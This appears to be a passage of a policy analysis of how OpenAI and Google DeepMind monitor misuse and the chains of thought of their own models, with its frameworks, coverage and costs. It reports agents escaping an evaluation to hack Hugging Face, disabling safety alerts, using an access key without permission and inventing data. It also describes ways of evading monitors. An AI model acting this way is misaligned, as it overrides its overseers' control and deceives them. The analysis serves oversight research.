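Companies do not fully separate the two kinds of monitoring. OpenAI lists users' requests, the model's answers and overall patterns of use as material for its misuse monitors, and lists monitoring of the model's reasoning separately, as a safeguard against misalignment. But it adds that misuse safeguards can also limit a misaligned model that tries to use its own or another model's dangerous abilities. For example, a filter can block instructions for making a nerve agent whether a person or an AI agent asks for them.

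OpenAI called the monitor in its o3 tests a "reasoning monitor" because the monitor itself reasons about the company's content policies. The name does not mean that the monitor reads the chain of thought of the model it checks.

The overlap grows when customers use agents, which can take hundreds of actions on one instruction. OpenAI designed its newest system for business customers mainly to find misuse across related conversations. OpenAI also describes another risk that develops over time, in which an agent keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. Suspending the account in that case would punish the user, who is the victim. The monitoring system may detect both problems, but the people who respond need to know which one they are dealing with.

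### Customers whose data the company does not keep

Banks, hospitals and other businesses often want a guarantee that an AI company will not store what they send. Under zero data retention, the company runs the model and then discards the conversation. OpenAI still runs automatic checks on this traffic, but they assess each interaction separately, so they can block an openly dangerous request but will miss an attacker who splits one into parts over a week.

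OpenAI approves customers for zero retention individually and makes them responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its rules. It also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customers' content out of its monitoring logs too. A business that wants its data stored in Canada, Japan or several other countries must use one of these two arrangements, so choosing where to store data can reduce what OpenAI can review. Under both arrangements, OpenAI still scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review.

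In April 2026, Anthropic recorded that it had finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. In June it began keeping data for 30 days from all business customers who used its new and most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that detection depends on comparing data "across time and accounts". Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists the stated aims as catching novel attacks, new jailbreaks and abuse spread over several requests, and reducing false alarms.

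Many customers objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement, especially in regulated industries. OpenAI took advantage of this in August by previewing Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's requirement. Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* presented this as a reversal. The Stack reported more precisely that customers must still store the data where Anthropic's systems can check it, but can keep it in their own cloud and under their own retention policies.

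| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | What the developer's staff can see | Can it find patterns across conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default | OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | Content, when they review it | Yes |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Nobody at OpenAI | Alerts only | No |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | Type and severity of an alert | Yes |
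| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | Flagged content | Partly |
| Anthropic, from Fable 5 | Anthropic, for 30 days | Retained data, under its access rules | Yes |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses | Depends on the customer's arrangement | Yes |

Customer-held storage restores much of the monitoring lost under zero retention. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's staff learn that an alert concerns, say, a serious cyberattack, but they cannot read the conversation behind it, so they have to decide whether to act on the automated alert alone. The customer can investigate and choose to share the content, which helps when one rogue employee is responsible, but a customer that is itself the attacker has no reason to cooperate.

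OpenAI can therefore withdraw zero retention for certain models by notifying a particular customer in writing, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. It may then keep flagged content and have people read it. This is the Safety Retention arrangement in the table, and OpenAI must already have some reason to suspect the customer before using it.

Anthropic has also left a temporary gap. According to its help page, Anthropic is phasing in the new safeguards from autumn 2026 and meanwhile offers eligible customers zero retention with Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for their internal business applications. Restricting the offer to known organisations and internal uses lowers the risk, but it still prevents Anthropic from comparing use over time, which the company had called necessary in June.

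### Models on other companies' clouds

Many businesses reach a developer's model through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The provider may then hold the contract, billing details and logs, so the developer can have less information for linking two suspicious accounts.

Contracts can close part of this gap. Anthropic's June rule explicitly applied to zero-retention customers, whether they came directly to Anthropic or used Amazon's Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft's Foundry. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations for safety purposes. The rule covered Anthropic's new, more capable models, so an attacker could still avoid some scrutiny by using an older model under the previous terms, though the help would be weaker.

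### Models with downloadable weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately. The developer doesn't see those users' requests, so it can't classify them or ban the people who send them. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies or force anyone to install a fix. A company that hosts the model could monitor its customers, but an attacker can avoid that company.

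When a developer releases a model's weights, it has to put any safeguards in place beforehand and assume that attackers will modify the model. OpenAI treats releasing weights as a significant change that can require a new assessment, and says its tests should match the access that attackers will have, for example by including further training. In August 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. It still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below its High level in both areas.

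The test supported releasing that model at that time. Unlike monitoring, it cannot show later that the judgement was wrong, and better retraining methods could draw more capability out of the same weights. If a model reaches the High level, two of OpenAI's three arguments, monitoring and trusted access, are unavailable once anyone can download it. That leaves only the model's built-in resistance to misuse, which retraining can weaken.

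### Why it does not cover training, testing or internal use

Misuse monitoring is designed for outside users, who may have bad intentions. In training, an automated program usually sets the model's tasks, and in testing the developer's own researchers do. The researchers' requests may look alarming but have a legitimate purpose, such as asking a model to hack a server to find out whether it can.

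Developers may also weaken misuse safeguards on purpose. To measure what a model can do, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. A filter that blocked dangerous requests would distort the measurement, so ordinary misuse controls may be switched off while a company explores its model's most dangerous abilities.

Internal deployment is less clear-cut. Employees are users too, and one could misuse a model, but the larger concern is that an agent with access to the company's code and systems might exceed its instructions. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that compares an agent's actions and reasoning with what the employee wanted and with the company's security rules.

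The processes in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework apply to models that OpenAI has released. They apply to models in internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

### Should misuse come first?

The argument for giving misuse priority is practical. Criminals and state-backed hackers already use these models to harm real organisations, and investigators know a good deal about how such groups behave. Companies can also measure progress by counting blocked attacks and false alarms, and by tracking how long it takes to fix a jailbreak. Evidence about a model's hidden aims is much harder to interpret, so a company with limited staff and computing power might reasonably focus first on harms it can identify.

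That argument was stronger in 2025 than it is after the incidents of 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test, and the model that prompted OpenAI's 11-day halt was in training, so even perfect monitoring of customers would not have stopped either incident. Monitoring customers also misses use by a company's own staff and systems, which use a new model before customers do and may use versions that the company never sells.

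The advantage in measurement is also smaller than it looks. The classifier tests cover only attacks that testers thought to try, and the threat reports omit whatever the companies missed. Developers have also begun to measure how well they monitor their own models. Business Today reported that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face activity through its expanded system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they had reached Hugging Face's systems. Replaying a known incident and testing against known jailbreaks are both favourable tests.

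Misuse monitoring deserves priority where outsiders can use a capable model. But it is a poor reason to delay monitoring the model itself, because misuse monitoring cannot cover the settings where a developer runs its newest models with the fewest restrictions on what they will attempt.

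## Does OpenAI commit to monitoring chain of thought, and does it do so?

OpenAI now monitors its most capable models through most of their training, testing and internal use, partly by reading their chains of thought, but neither of its frameworks commits it to this. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists readable reasoning as one of several possible safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 mentions chain-of-thought monitoring only to describe models that can evade it. OpenAI set its monitoring requirements in blog posts after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

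### Readable reasoning as one option among many

In an appendix to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets out five claims it could make to show that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm:

- The model cannot carry out harmful tasks on its own.
- It applies human values consistently, even in unfamiliar situations.
- It understands and follows instructions, and those instructions rule out severe harm.
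- People and other AI systems oversee its actions well enough to stop harm.
- It lacks the access it would need to do damage.

One of the four safeguards under the claim about oversight is that the "Model's reasoning is provided faithfully and interpretably to humans to review". The others are a monitoring AI that supervises the agent's actions, a system that requires human approval for those actions, and an uneditable log of every action, which automated checks search afterwards.

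This wording sets a demanding standard for the model, because a chain of thought is faithful only if it reflects what really drives the model's behaviour. However, it commits OpenAI to little, because OpenAI does not say how much of the reasoning anyone must check. People may be able to review the reasoning but never read it.

The list does not bind OpenAI either. The company needs only "one or more" of the five claims for each plausible known route to severe harm, so it could restrict a model's access without monitoring its chain of thought. It calls the safeguards "potential" and says that many of the techniques need further research and that they "should not be construed as a definitive or comprehensive list".

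The binding part of the framework concerns the result. When a model reaches High cyber capability, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards against misalignment before using it internally on a large scale. OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report that links each route to harm with the safeguards against it, describes how well those safeguards work and assesses the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

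OpenAI suggests that testers train an agent to be as adversarial as they like, or act as one themselves, and check that the monitor catches a high share of the harmful behaviour. It also suggests studying whether staff understand the monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. It doesn't say what result would count as a pass for either test.

There is a reasonable case for committing to a result and leaving the method open. Chains of thought may become less informative as models change, and a company bound to read them could be stuck using a monitor that no longer worked. The present wording lets OpenAI switch to activation probes or tighter isolation, but it also lets OpenAI alone decide what counts as sufficient. A promise to monitor, say, every evaluation in which a model uses tools would be narrower, but an auditor could check whether OpenAI had kept it. OpenAI's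 own judgement about where it needed monitors proved wrong in July 2026, which strengthens the case for a narrower promise.

### Evading a monitor as a level of risk

OpenAI says it publishes the Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy Senate Bill 53, so a firm commitment to monitoring chain of thought would most naturally appear there. The framework mentions chain of thought in its three tiers for loss of control. A Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks but deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection under a variety of tests, "including the capability to evade chain of thought monitoring". At Tier 3, monitoring the model and its reasoning "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control".

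These tiers treat the failure of chain-of-thought monitoring as a sign of danger. To place a model in one of them, OpenAI would have to test whether a monitor could still catch the model, which implies having a monitor to test. But OpenAI attaches no specific safeguard to any tier, and it calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement.

The section on mitigations does not mention monitoring models' reasoning. The section on incidents lists "automated monitoring" among the ways OpenAI might learn of a problem, alongside reports from employees, users, regulators and the press. OpenAI is more definite about containment, stating that it runs models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and restricts their outgoing network connections by default.

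If this document had a monitoring clause, the 30-day rule for explaining material changes would apply to it. OpenAI also promises to keep the document up to date with its procedures for complying with the Californian and European rules, which gives it a reason to add the monitoring it has introduced since May.

### The rewrite announced in August

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI wrote that the revision would bring monitoring, alignment and security together "across training and deployment", but gave no date.

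As of early December, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework still appears to be the current one. The framework calls for a review at least once a year but doesn't require a new version each time. On 5 November, two months after Astra's designation, OpenAI rated another model Critical under the framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

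The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the recommendations for reinforcement learning that OpenAI published on 29 September. They include live monitoring with high recall, meaning it catches a large share of the real problems, and alerts that can pause a run automatically. OpenAI also recommends storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, which it had listed as a possible safeguard in April 2025. It calls these best practices that it expects to change, and says it is "working on a framework to codify" them. The recommendations do not cover internal or external deployment.

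### Monitoring its own coding agents

OpenAI was monitoring reasoning well before these announcements. In March 2026 it described how it monitored the coding agents that its own employees used. *OpenAI's Internal Coding Agents Are Already Being Monitored for Misalignment in Production* (ScatterAI, 2026) stressed that the company was analysing reasoning from real work, whereas earlier studies had used controlled laboratory settings. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) identified the monitor as GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model, running at its maximum reasoning effort.

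The monitor had flagged every problem that employees reported independently, as well as others they had not reported. A commenter on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, the version of OpenAI's account posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that this was a low bar. Suppose that agents misbehave 40 times in a month and employees report 10 cases. A monitor that flags those 10 and 5 others would meet this bar but miss 25 cases. The commenter also asked how OpenAI tested the monitor against attempts to avoid it.

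A reply, apparently from someone at OpenAI, argued that a model would have to come up with such an attempt itself, and that the monitor would probably notice the planning because OpenAI's models seemed unable to control what they wrote in their reasoning. That argument is less convincing now than it was in March. In October, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, OpenAI said that its advanced models, including Astra, had gained more control over what their reasoning reveals.

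OpenAI also monitored long-running sessions, in which an agent works on one task for an extended time. In July it disclosed problems with the internal use of an unreleased model and explained how it had responded. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, quotes an employee who thought it was a good sign that OpenAI had withdrawn a popular system for more testing, even though this slowed its own work. thezvi welcomed the decision but thought it was a bad sign that such a step counted as good news.

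### An evaluation without monitors

The Hugging Face incident began in a setting that OpenAI was not monitoring for misalignment. The company was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym on IM1, a research model it used only internally. According to Diario TI, which draws on OpenAI's reports, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

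The agents turned an internal software repository into a message board, where they shared ways to exploit security flaws with each other, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. Written discussion among many agents should give a monitor a good deal of evidence, but OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active in the evaluation.

The gap arose because OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs. It explained in August that it considered these the riskiest workloads because they could combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It acknowledged that it had not monitored all other work in which models used tools. In the July evaluation, isolation was supposed to prevent network access, but it failed, and no misalignment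 monitor was in place to raise an alarm.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the workloads one by one. Some could resume under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

### What OpenAI required from August

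In the same post, OpenAI required monitoring of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. Engadget described Sol in September as OpenAI's most powerful publicly available model. For Astra, OpenAI required monitoring whenever the model ran with tools, for any purpose.

The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An hour could therefore pass between the concern and the pause even if everyone met the targets.

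OpenAI's commitments in these sentences vary in strength. Monitoring is "required", the alert time is an aim, and "in our current implementation" staff "are expected" to pause. All three appear in a post that OpenAI can replace without revising either framework.

Monitoring also adds to the compute needed for inference (running a model to produce output). OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute that it monitors, so a company that monitored half of its inference at that rate would use 10% more inference compute in total. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security requirements have also caused significant costs and delays.

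These costs are evidence that OpenAI takes the problem seriously, since a company interested only in appearances could have chosen something cheaper. They also give OpenAI a reason to cut back on monitoring, because a competitor without such a system can spend the same computing power on research or customers.

### Why detection cannot exceed coverage

A monitor can detect only what it examines. Suppose that a developer monitors 80% of its models' activity, and that 100 incidents occur, spread evenly across all of it. About 80 of them happen where the monitor is running. A perfect monitor would catch those 80 and none of the other 20. A monitor that recognises 90% of the incidents it examines would catch 72:

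share detected = coverage × detection rate = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Improving this monitor can raise the result from 72% to 80%. To get any further, the developer has to monitor more activity.

Incidents are unlikely to be spread evenly across sessions, so anyone judging a company's monitoring coverage needs to know which activity it leaves out as well as how much. For example, a company might monitor 9,800 of its 10,000 agent sessions, or 98%. If the other 200 are hacking evaluations, and 6 of the year's 10 serious incidents happen in them, even a perfect monitor can catch at most 4.

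The failure in July was a lack of coverage. OpenAI ran no monitors on the evaluation, so the quality of the monitors it ran elsewhere made no difference to whether it detected the escape.

### Coverage by the autumn

OpenAI described a broader monitoring system on 29 October. According to Diario TI, OpenAI monitors models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra in every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every other setting where they run with tools. It also monitors most workloads for models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal use of Codex, its coding agent.

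The October account breaks down monitoring coverage by model capability, while OpenAI's 18 November summary breaks it down by where the model is running. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether coverage grew in the three weeks between them.

| Date of statement | What OpenAI said it monitored | What remained outside or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Coding agents used by its staff | Training and evaluations |
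| 18 August, on earlier practice | Mainly internal deployments of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning | Some other work with tools, including the July evaluation |
| 18 August, new requirements | Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, from Sol upwards; all use of Astra with tools | How much other work by models below Astra's level |
| 29 October | All training runs, evaluations and tool use at Astra's level; most work by models above GPT-5.5 Thinking; all internal Codex use | Which work "most" leaves out |
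| 18 November | Most internal and external deployment settings; all internal deployments with tools | Which settings "most" leaves out, and how much activity they contain |

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system's four layers, which let OpenAI use little computing power on ordinary activity and more on suspicious cases. Activation probes screen the model's internal activity, and a reviewing model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent examines the wider context. For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the transcript with other evidence, such as network logs, to decide whether to alert a person.

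Only the later layers read the chain of thought. Activity from frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of Codex skips the probes and goes directly to the reviewing model. For other monitored activity, the reviewing model receives what the probes flag and a random 5% of the rest. The system therefore covers some activity whose chain of thought no model reads.

OpenAI sends the random sample because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. If the probes missed one kind completely, the reviewer would still see about one in 20 cases of that kind. After 20 independent cases, the chance that at least one had reached the reviewer would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. OpenAI can therefore use the sample to discover kinds of misalignment that the probes miss, but the sample is unlikely to stop any particular incident.

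### From an alert to a stopped run

Highest-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, but false alarms have kept the company from paging staff around the clock for everything it monitors. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour. Paging for other work is limited to office hours. OpenAI monitors all internal Codex use and can investigate the records, but paging for it is currently switched off.

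Automatic pauses could fill part of this gap. NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts can already pause the affected work during an investigation. OpenAI is also developing a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. Staff would then not have to stop the work themselves, as they were expected to under the August procedure.

IT之家 describes an OpenAI system called Control Room that halts further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop order. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research project having its own way to shut down.

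### The replay and a real escape

When OpenAI replayed the July incident through the expanded system, the alarm came more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to intervene.

The replay is evidence that the new monitors recognise the kind of behaviour that went undetected in July because they were not running, but it is evidence of little else. OpenAI ran the test itself, and Diario TI found no published independent validation. The company had also expanded the system after the incident, so it already knew what this failure looked like. The replay did not test how staff would respond, since nobody had to interpret an unexpected warning or decide to stop an expensive evaluation. A 30-hour margin is comfortable if someone is on call, but less so if nobody sees the alert until office hours.

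The escape in September that led to OpenAI's 11-day halt provides better evidence, because the monitors were handling live events that nobody had selected. They flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The monitoring and the response worked, but this was a frontier training run, the only kind of work for which OpenAI pages staff at any hour. A single success also cannot show how often the monitors miss something, because OpenAI may never learn of the misses.

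### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

If OpenAI monitored a model's reasoning during training and lowered the reward whenever the reasoning revealed misconduct, the model might learn to leave misconduct out of its reasoning while still engaging in it. OpenAI has observed this effect in its own research.

For this reason, OpenAI does not change the reward when a training example sets off a misalignment monitor, and it keeps the example in the training data. In its September guidelines, OpenAI also recommends, for the same reason, that the automated graders that score a model not see its reasoning. The monitors run alongside training, so training does not have to wait for them to finish.

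This policy protects the chain of thought as a source of evidence, but it also means that a high reward earned by cheating stands even after the monitor has found the cheating, so training may reinforce it. OpenAI tries to correct this at the level of the whole training run. According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI tracks the monitors' flags over the course of training, uses them to investigate how training contributes to the behaviour, and considers them when deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

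### Monitoring customers' agents

OpenAI also uses a version of the system to monitor reasoning when customers run models with tools, but only for models above the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

The external version is weaker than the internal one and does not routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. Where the product allows automatic intervention, it can pause a conversation and show the user information about the problem, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Notifying customers makes sense when an agent has gone beyond its instructions, because the customer is the likely victim and knows best what the agent was supposed to do. If the customer is causing the harm, notifying them makes less sense, and OpenAI has to rely on its misuse monitoring instead.

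Coverage is also uneven. For customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models, the system covers tool use through one of the company's interfaces but not another. It also complies with zero data retention, so the monitor may have access to little of the earlier conversation.

### What the monitors find

OpenAI publishes some of what it learns from monitoring in misalignment reports, which it introduced in September. Engadget described the first six incidents. In one, a model looking up earnings figures for a California county used an exposed access key without permission, then invented the figures when it still could not find them. When OpenAI announced the reports, it said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

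In October, ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that agents had weakened or turned off an internal monitoring system's alerts during two coding tasks. OpenAI was still assessing whether its models tended to avoid monitoring more generally. It has also described an agent that disabled security alerts because it thought an instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, also covered the alerts. That looks more like a misunderstanding than an attempt to hide, but people can miss a monitor's warnings in either case.

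OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour. It tests them on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. In these tests, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on Terra and Luna, two other models in the same family, partly because OpenAI had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tested the internal monitoring as it stood before the August expansion and found gaps in its coverage and other weaknesses, most of which OpenAI says it has fixed. Outsiders have a rough idea of how much activity the system covers, but they cannot calculate what share of misbehaviour it catches because OpenAI's October account gave no detection rates.

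## What does Google DeepMind's framework say about monitoring reasoning?

Google has mentioned chain-of-thought monitoring in its Frontier Safety Framework since February 2025 but has never promised to use it in every case. Under the current version, Google must add safeguards, such as chain-of-thought monitoring, if it judges the risk from using a model internally to be unacceptable. Google has also removed the threshold at which such monitoring would no longer be enough.

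### Two levels of instrumental reasoning

Google set out its original approach in version 2.0 of its framework, dated 4 February 2025. A section on "deceptive alignment" dealt with the risk that AI systems would purposefully undermine human control. Google took no position on how likely this was but wanted to prepare for it. Shah and Farquhar, of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that no other company had put a section on misalignment in such a framework before.

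The section set two thresholds for instrumental reasoning, which is working out what steps would serve a goal. Both concern a model's situational awareness (its ability to work out and use relevant details of its deployment setting) and its stealth (its ability to get around basic oversight). A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 when these abilities are strong enough that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. It reaches Level 2 when Google cannot rule this out even while monitoring the model's relevant outputs, including its written reasoning.

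Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers, and staff review its changes only on weekdays. A Level 1 model could infer the schedule and delay a forbidden change until Saturday to avoid review. If it has to plan this in writing, a monitor that reads its chain of thought can catch the plan before the change is made. A Level 2 model could make the same plan without writing anything the monitor would recognise.

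Each level marks the point at which one argument for a model's safety fails. Below Level 1, a developer can argue that the model is incapable of substantially undermining human control. Once the model reaches Level 1, the developer has to argue that automated monitoring would catch it if it tried to do so. In version 2.0, Google said developers should test that claim with a "control evaluation", in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, which have to hold even if the model is trying to undermine human control. The model reaches Level 2 when monitoring can no longer pass such a test. Google offered no safeguard for that level and described safeguards for it as a subject of active research.

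### How the wording changed

In February 2025, Google wrote that it believed an automated monitor on "the model's explicit reasoning (e.g. chain-of-thought output)" was an effective safeguard at Level 1. The monitor would look for illicit instrumental reasoning in high-stakes deployments. But elsewhere in the document, Google wrote only that monitoring "may be applied" and warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

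Google weakened the section in version 3.0, dated 22 September 2025. It kept both levels with almost the same definitions, but now described monitoring as "one possible mitigation" that it might apply in high-stakes internal deployments. It removed the control evaluations, called the whole section "illustrative only", and left misalignment out of its list of risk domains. It also attached no explicit risk acceptance criteria to the levels, which would state when Google will treat a risk as low enough to proceed. Without these criteria, the framework would have required no response if a model reached either level.

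Version 3.0 was firmer in its treatment of automated AI research. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained that Google would also address misalignment through its thresholds for such research. Models at those thresholds might act without direction, and Google would probably build them into its own development process, so it extended its safety case reviews, which had applied before external launches, to large-scale internal deployments of these models. Google listed "monitoring and escalation" among the safeguards for them but did not mention chain of thought. It also removed its warning that its own adoption might depend on other companies.

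In version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, Google merged misalignment and AI research into one risk domain. It turned Level 1 into the Tracked Capability Level called Stealth and Situational Awareness, with nearly the same definition, and dropped Level 2. The framework still mentions chain of thought in two places. A glossary lists it among the things Google may monitor in a deployed model, and the text on the stealth threshold gives "chain-of-thought monitoring on high-risk deployments" as an example of an additional safeguard. Google says additional safeguards "will be applied" if it judges the remaining risk from internal deployment unacceptable without them.

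| | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for monitoring | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, illustrative | Stealth and Situational Awareness |
| Status of chain-of-thought monitoring | Google believes it is effective and "may" apply it | One possible safeguard, which Google "may" apply | An example of what Google will add if it finds the risk unacceptable |
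| Where the monitor would run | High-stakes deployments | High-stakes internal deployments | High-risk internal deployments |
| Terms for accepting misalignment risk | A proposed safety case | None | Yes |
| Threshold at which monitoring no longer suffices | Level 2 | Level 2, illustrative | None |

Version 3.1 of the framework was the newest on Google DeepMind's public list at the end of July 2026. The company's October report on its Gemini 4 Argon model still uses Tracked Capability Levels, which suggests that no later version had replaced 3.1 by then.

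### What followed from the merger

At the stealth threshold, the framework now requires Google to assess the remaining misalignment risk periodically and to find it acceptable before external release or high-risk internal use. Version 3.0 required neither step at Level 1.

But the merger also moved the threshold to a lower tier. Level 1 was a Critical level, while the stealth threshold is only a Tracked one, even though it still describes a model that might significantly undermine human control. Google requires a safety case only at Critical levels, and the two in the merged domain measure how far a model accelerates or automates AI research. A model that was very good at evading oversight but contributed little to AI research would therefore stay in the lower tier.

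This arrangement makes some sense, because a model that does much of a company's AI research has access to valuable code and may help to train its successors, so it could do more damage than an equally stealthy model with a minor job. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research organisation GovAI, says Google presumably merged the domains because the threats and safeguards are similar. However, one of Google's own examples of high-risk internal use is building security infrastructure, where a stealthy model could do serious harm without any talent for AI research.

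Google also changed which internal uses of a research-capable model need a safety case, from "large scale" deployments to "high-risk" ones. The requirement would now clearly cover a dozen engineers who use an agent to rewrite security software, and it might exempt thousands of employees who use the same model to draft emails. The new test is based more closely on risk, but it depends on Google classifying each use correctly.

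When Google removed Level 2, it gave up a published point at which it would have had to acknowledge that its monitors were no longer enough. The change removed no safeguards, because Google had never specified any for that level. Google can still take a monitor's weaknesses into account, since its risk assessments may consider the likelihood that a model could circumvent or disable the safeguards. By contrast, OpenAI's exploratory tiers for loss of control still include a model that can reliably evade chain-of-thought monitoring.

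### How firm the current clause is

Suppose Google wants an agent to maintain the software that controls access to its data centres, which would probably count as high-risk internal use. Google would first decide whether the agent's model had reached the stealth threshold. If it had, Google would assess the remaining risk, considering the model's abilities and tendencies and the defences already in place. If Google found that risk acceptable, the agent could start work without a monitor reading its reasoning. Otherwise, Google would have to add safeguards, but it could limit the agent's permissions instead of monitoring its chain of thought.

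Google therefore promises to reduce the risk to a level it considers acceptable. OpenAI's commitment for models with High cyber capability is similar in that it also specifies the result and leaves the method open. Unlike OpenAI's, Google's clause names chain-of-thought monitoring alongside the threshold it is meant for, but it doesn't require Google to use it.

The GovAI analysis calls the definition of the stealth threshold "notably vague" and notes that Google does not say which tests would show that a model had reached it. The analysis considers this threshold arguably the most important of the new ones to get right. It also criticises the governance section for not specifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

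The framework's other route to acceptance is a judgement that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies, and Google's own researchers give a reason to be cautious about it. Shah and Farquhar write that alignment tests would be hugely important if they still worked on a model that was hiding its aims, but that designing them seems "very intractable". Google DeepMind does test whether its models take opportunities for sabotage in realistic situations drawn from deployment. Shah and Farquhar expect such tests to catch early models that scheme clumsily, but probably not models that scheme very competently. A mistaken judgement about tendencies would also matter most for a competent schemer.

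The clause mostly does not cover training and testing. Google defines internal deployment as releasing a model to its employees for internal use, and it does not require deployment safeguards for "further development". An evaluation like the one from which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face would not clearly count as a deployment. Google says it applies safety measures throughout a model's life, including in training, but it does not commit to monitoring reasoning during training.

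The clause may still have more legal weight than OpenAI's more detailed monitoring rules, which appear only in blog posts. According to the GovAI analysis, Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, does not appear to have published a separate document to comply with the new laws. California would therefore probably hold Google to the Frontier Safety Framework under Senate Bill 53. If Google found a risk unacceptable and then added no safeguards, it would be breaking its own published rule. But a regulator would find it much harder to show that Google should have found the risk unacceptable.

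### The effort to keep reasoning readable

Over the past two years, Shah and Farquhar's team has worked on keeping models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. They write that when they began, the prevailing opinion they heard was that a chain of thought was often unfaithful to the model's real reasoning and therefore effectively useless. They believe their work helped change this opinion and led to a "tentative industry consensus" that readable reasoning is worth preserving.

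Shah and Farquhar's main argument is that a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, so the written steps should contain information about what it is doing. It can solve an easy problem without writing anything down, so any reasoning it does write may have little to do with how it reached the answer. Many of the most worrying forms of misbehaviour would require difficult reasoning, so they expect the chain of thought to be informative in those cases.

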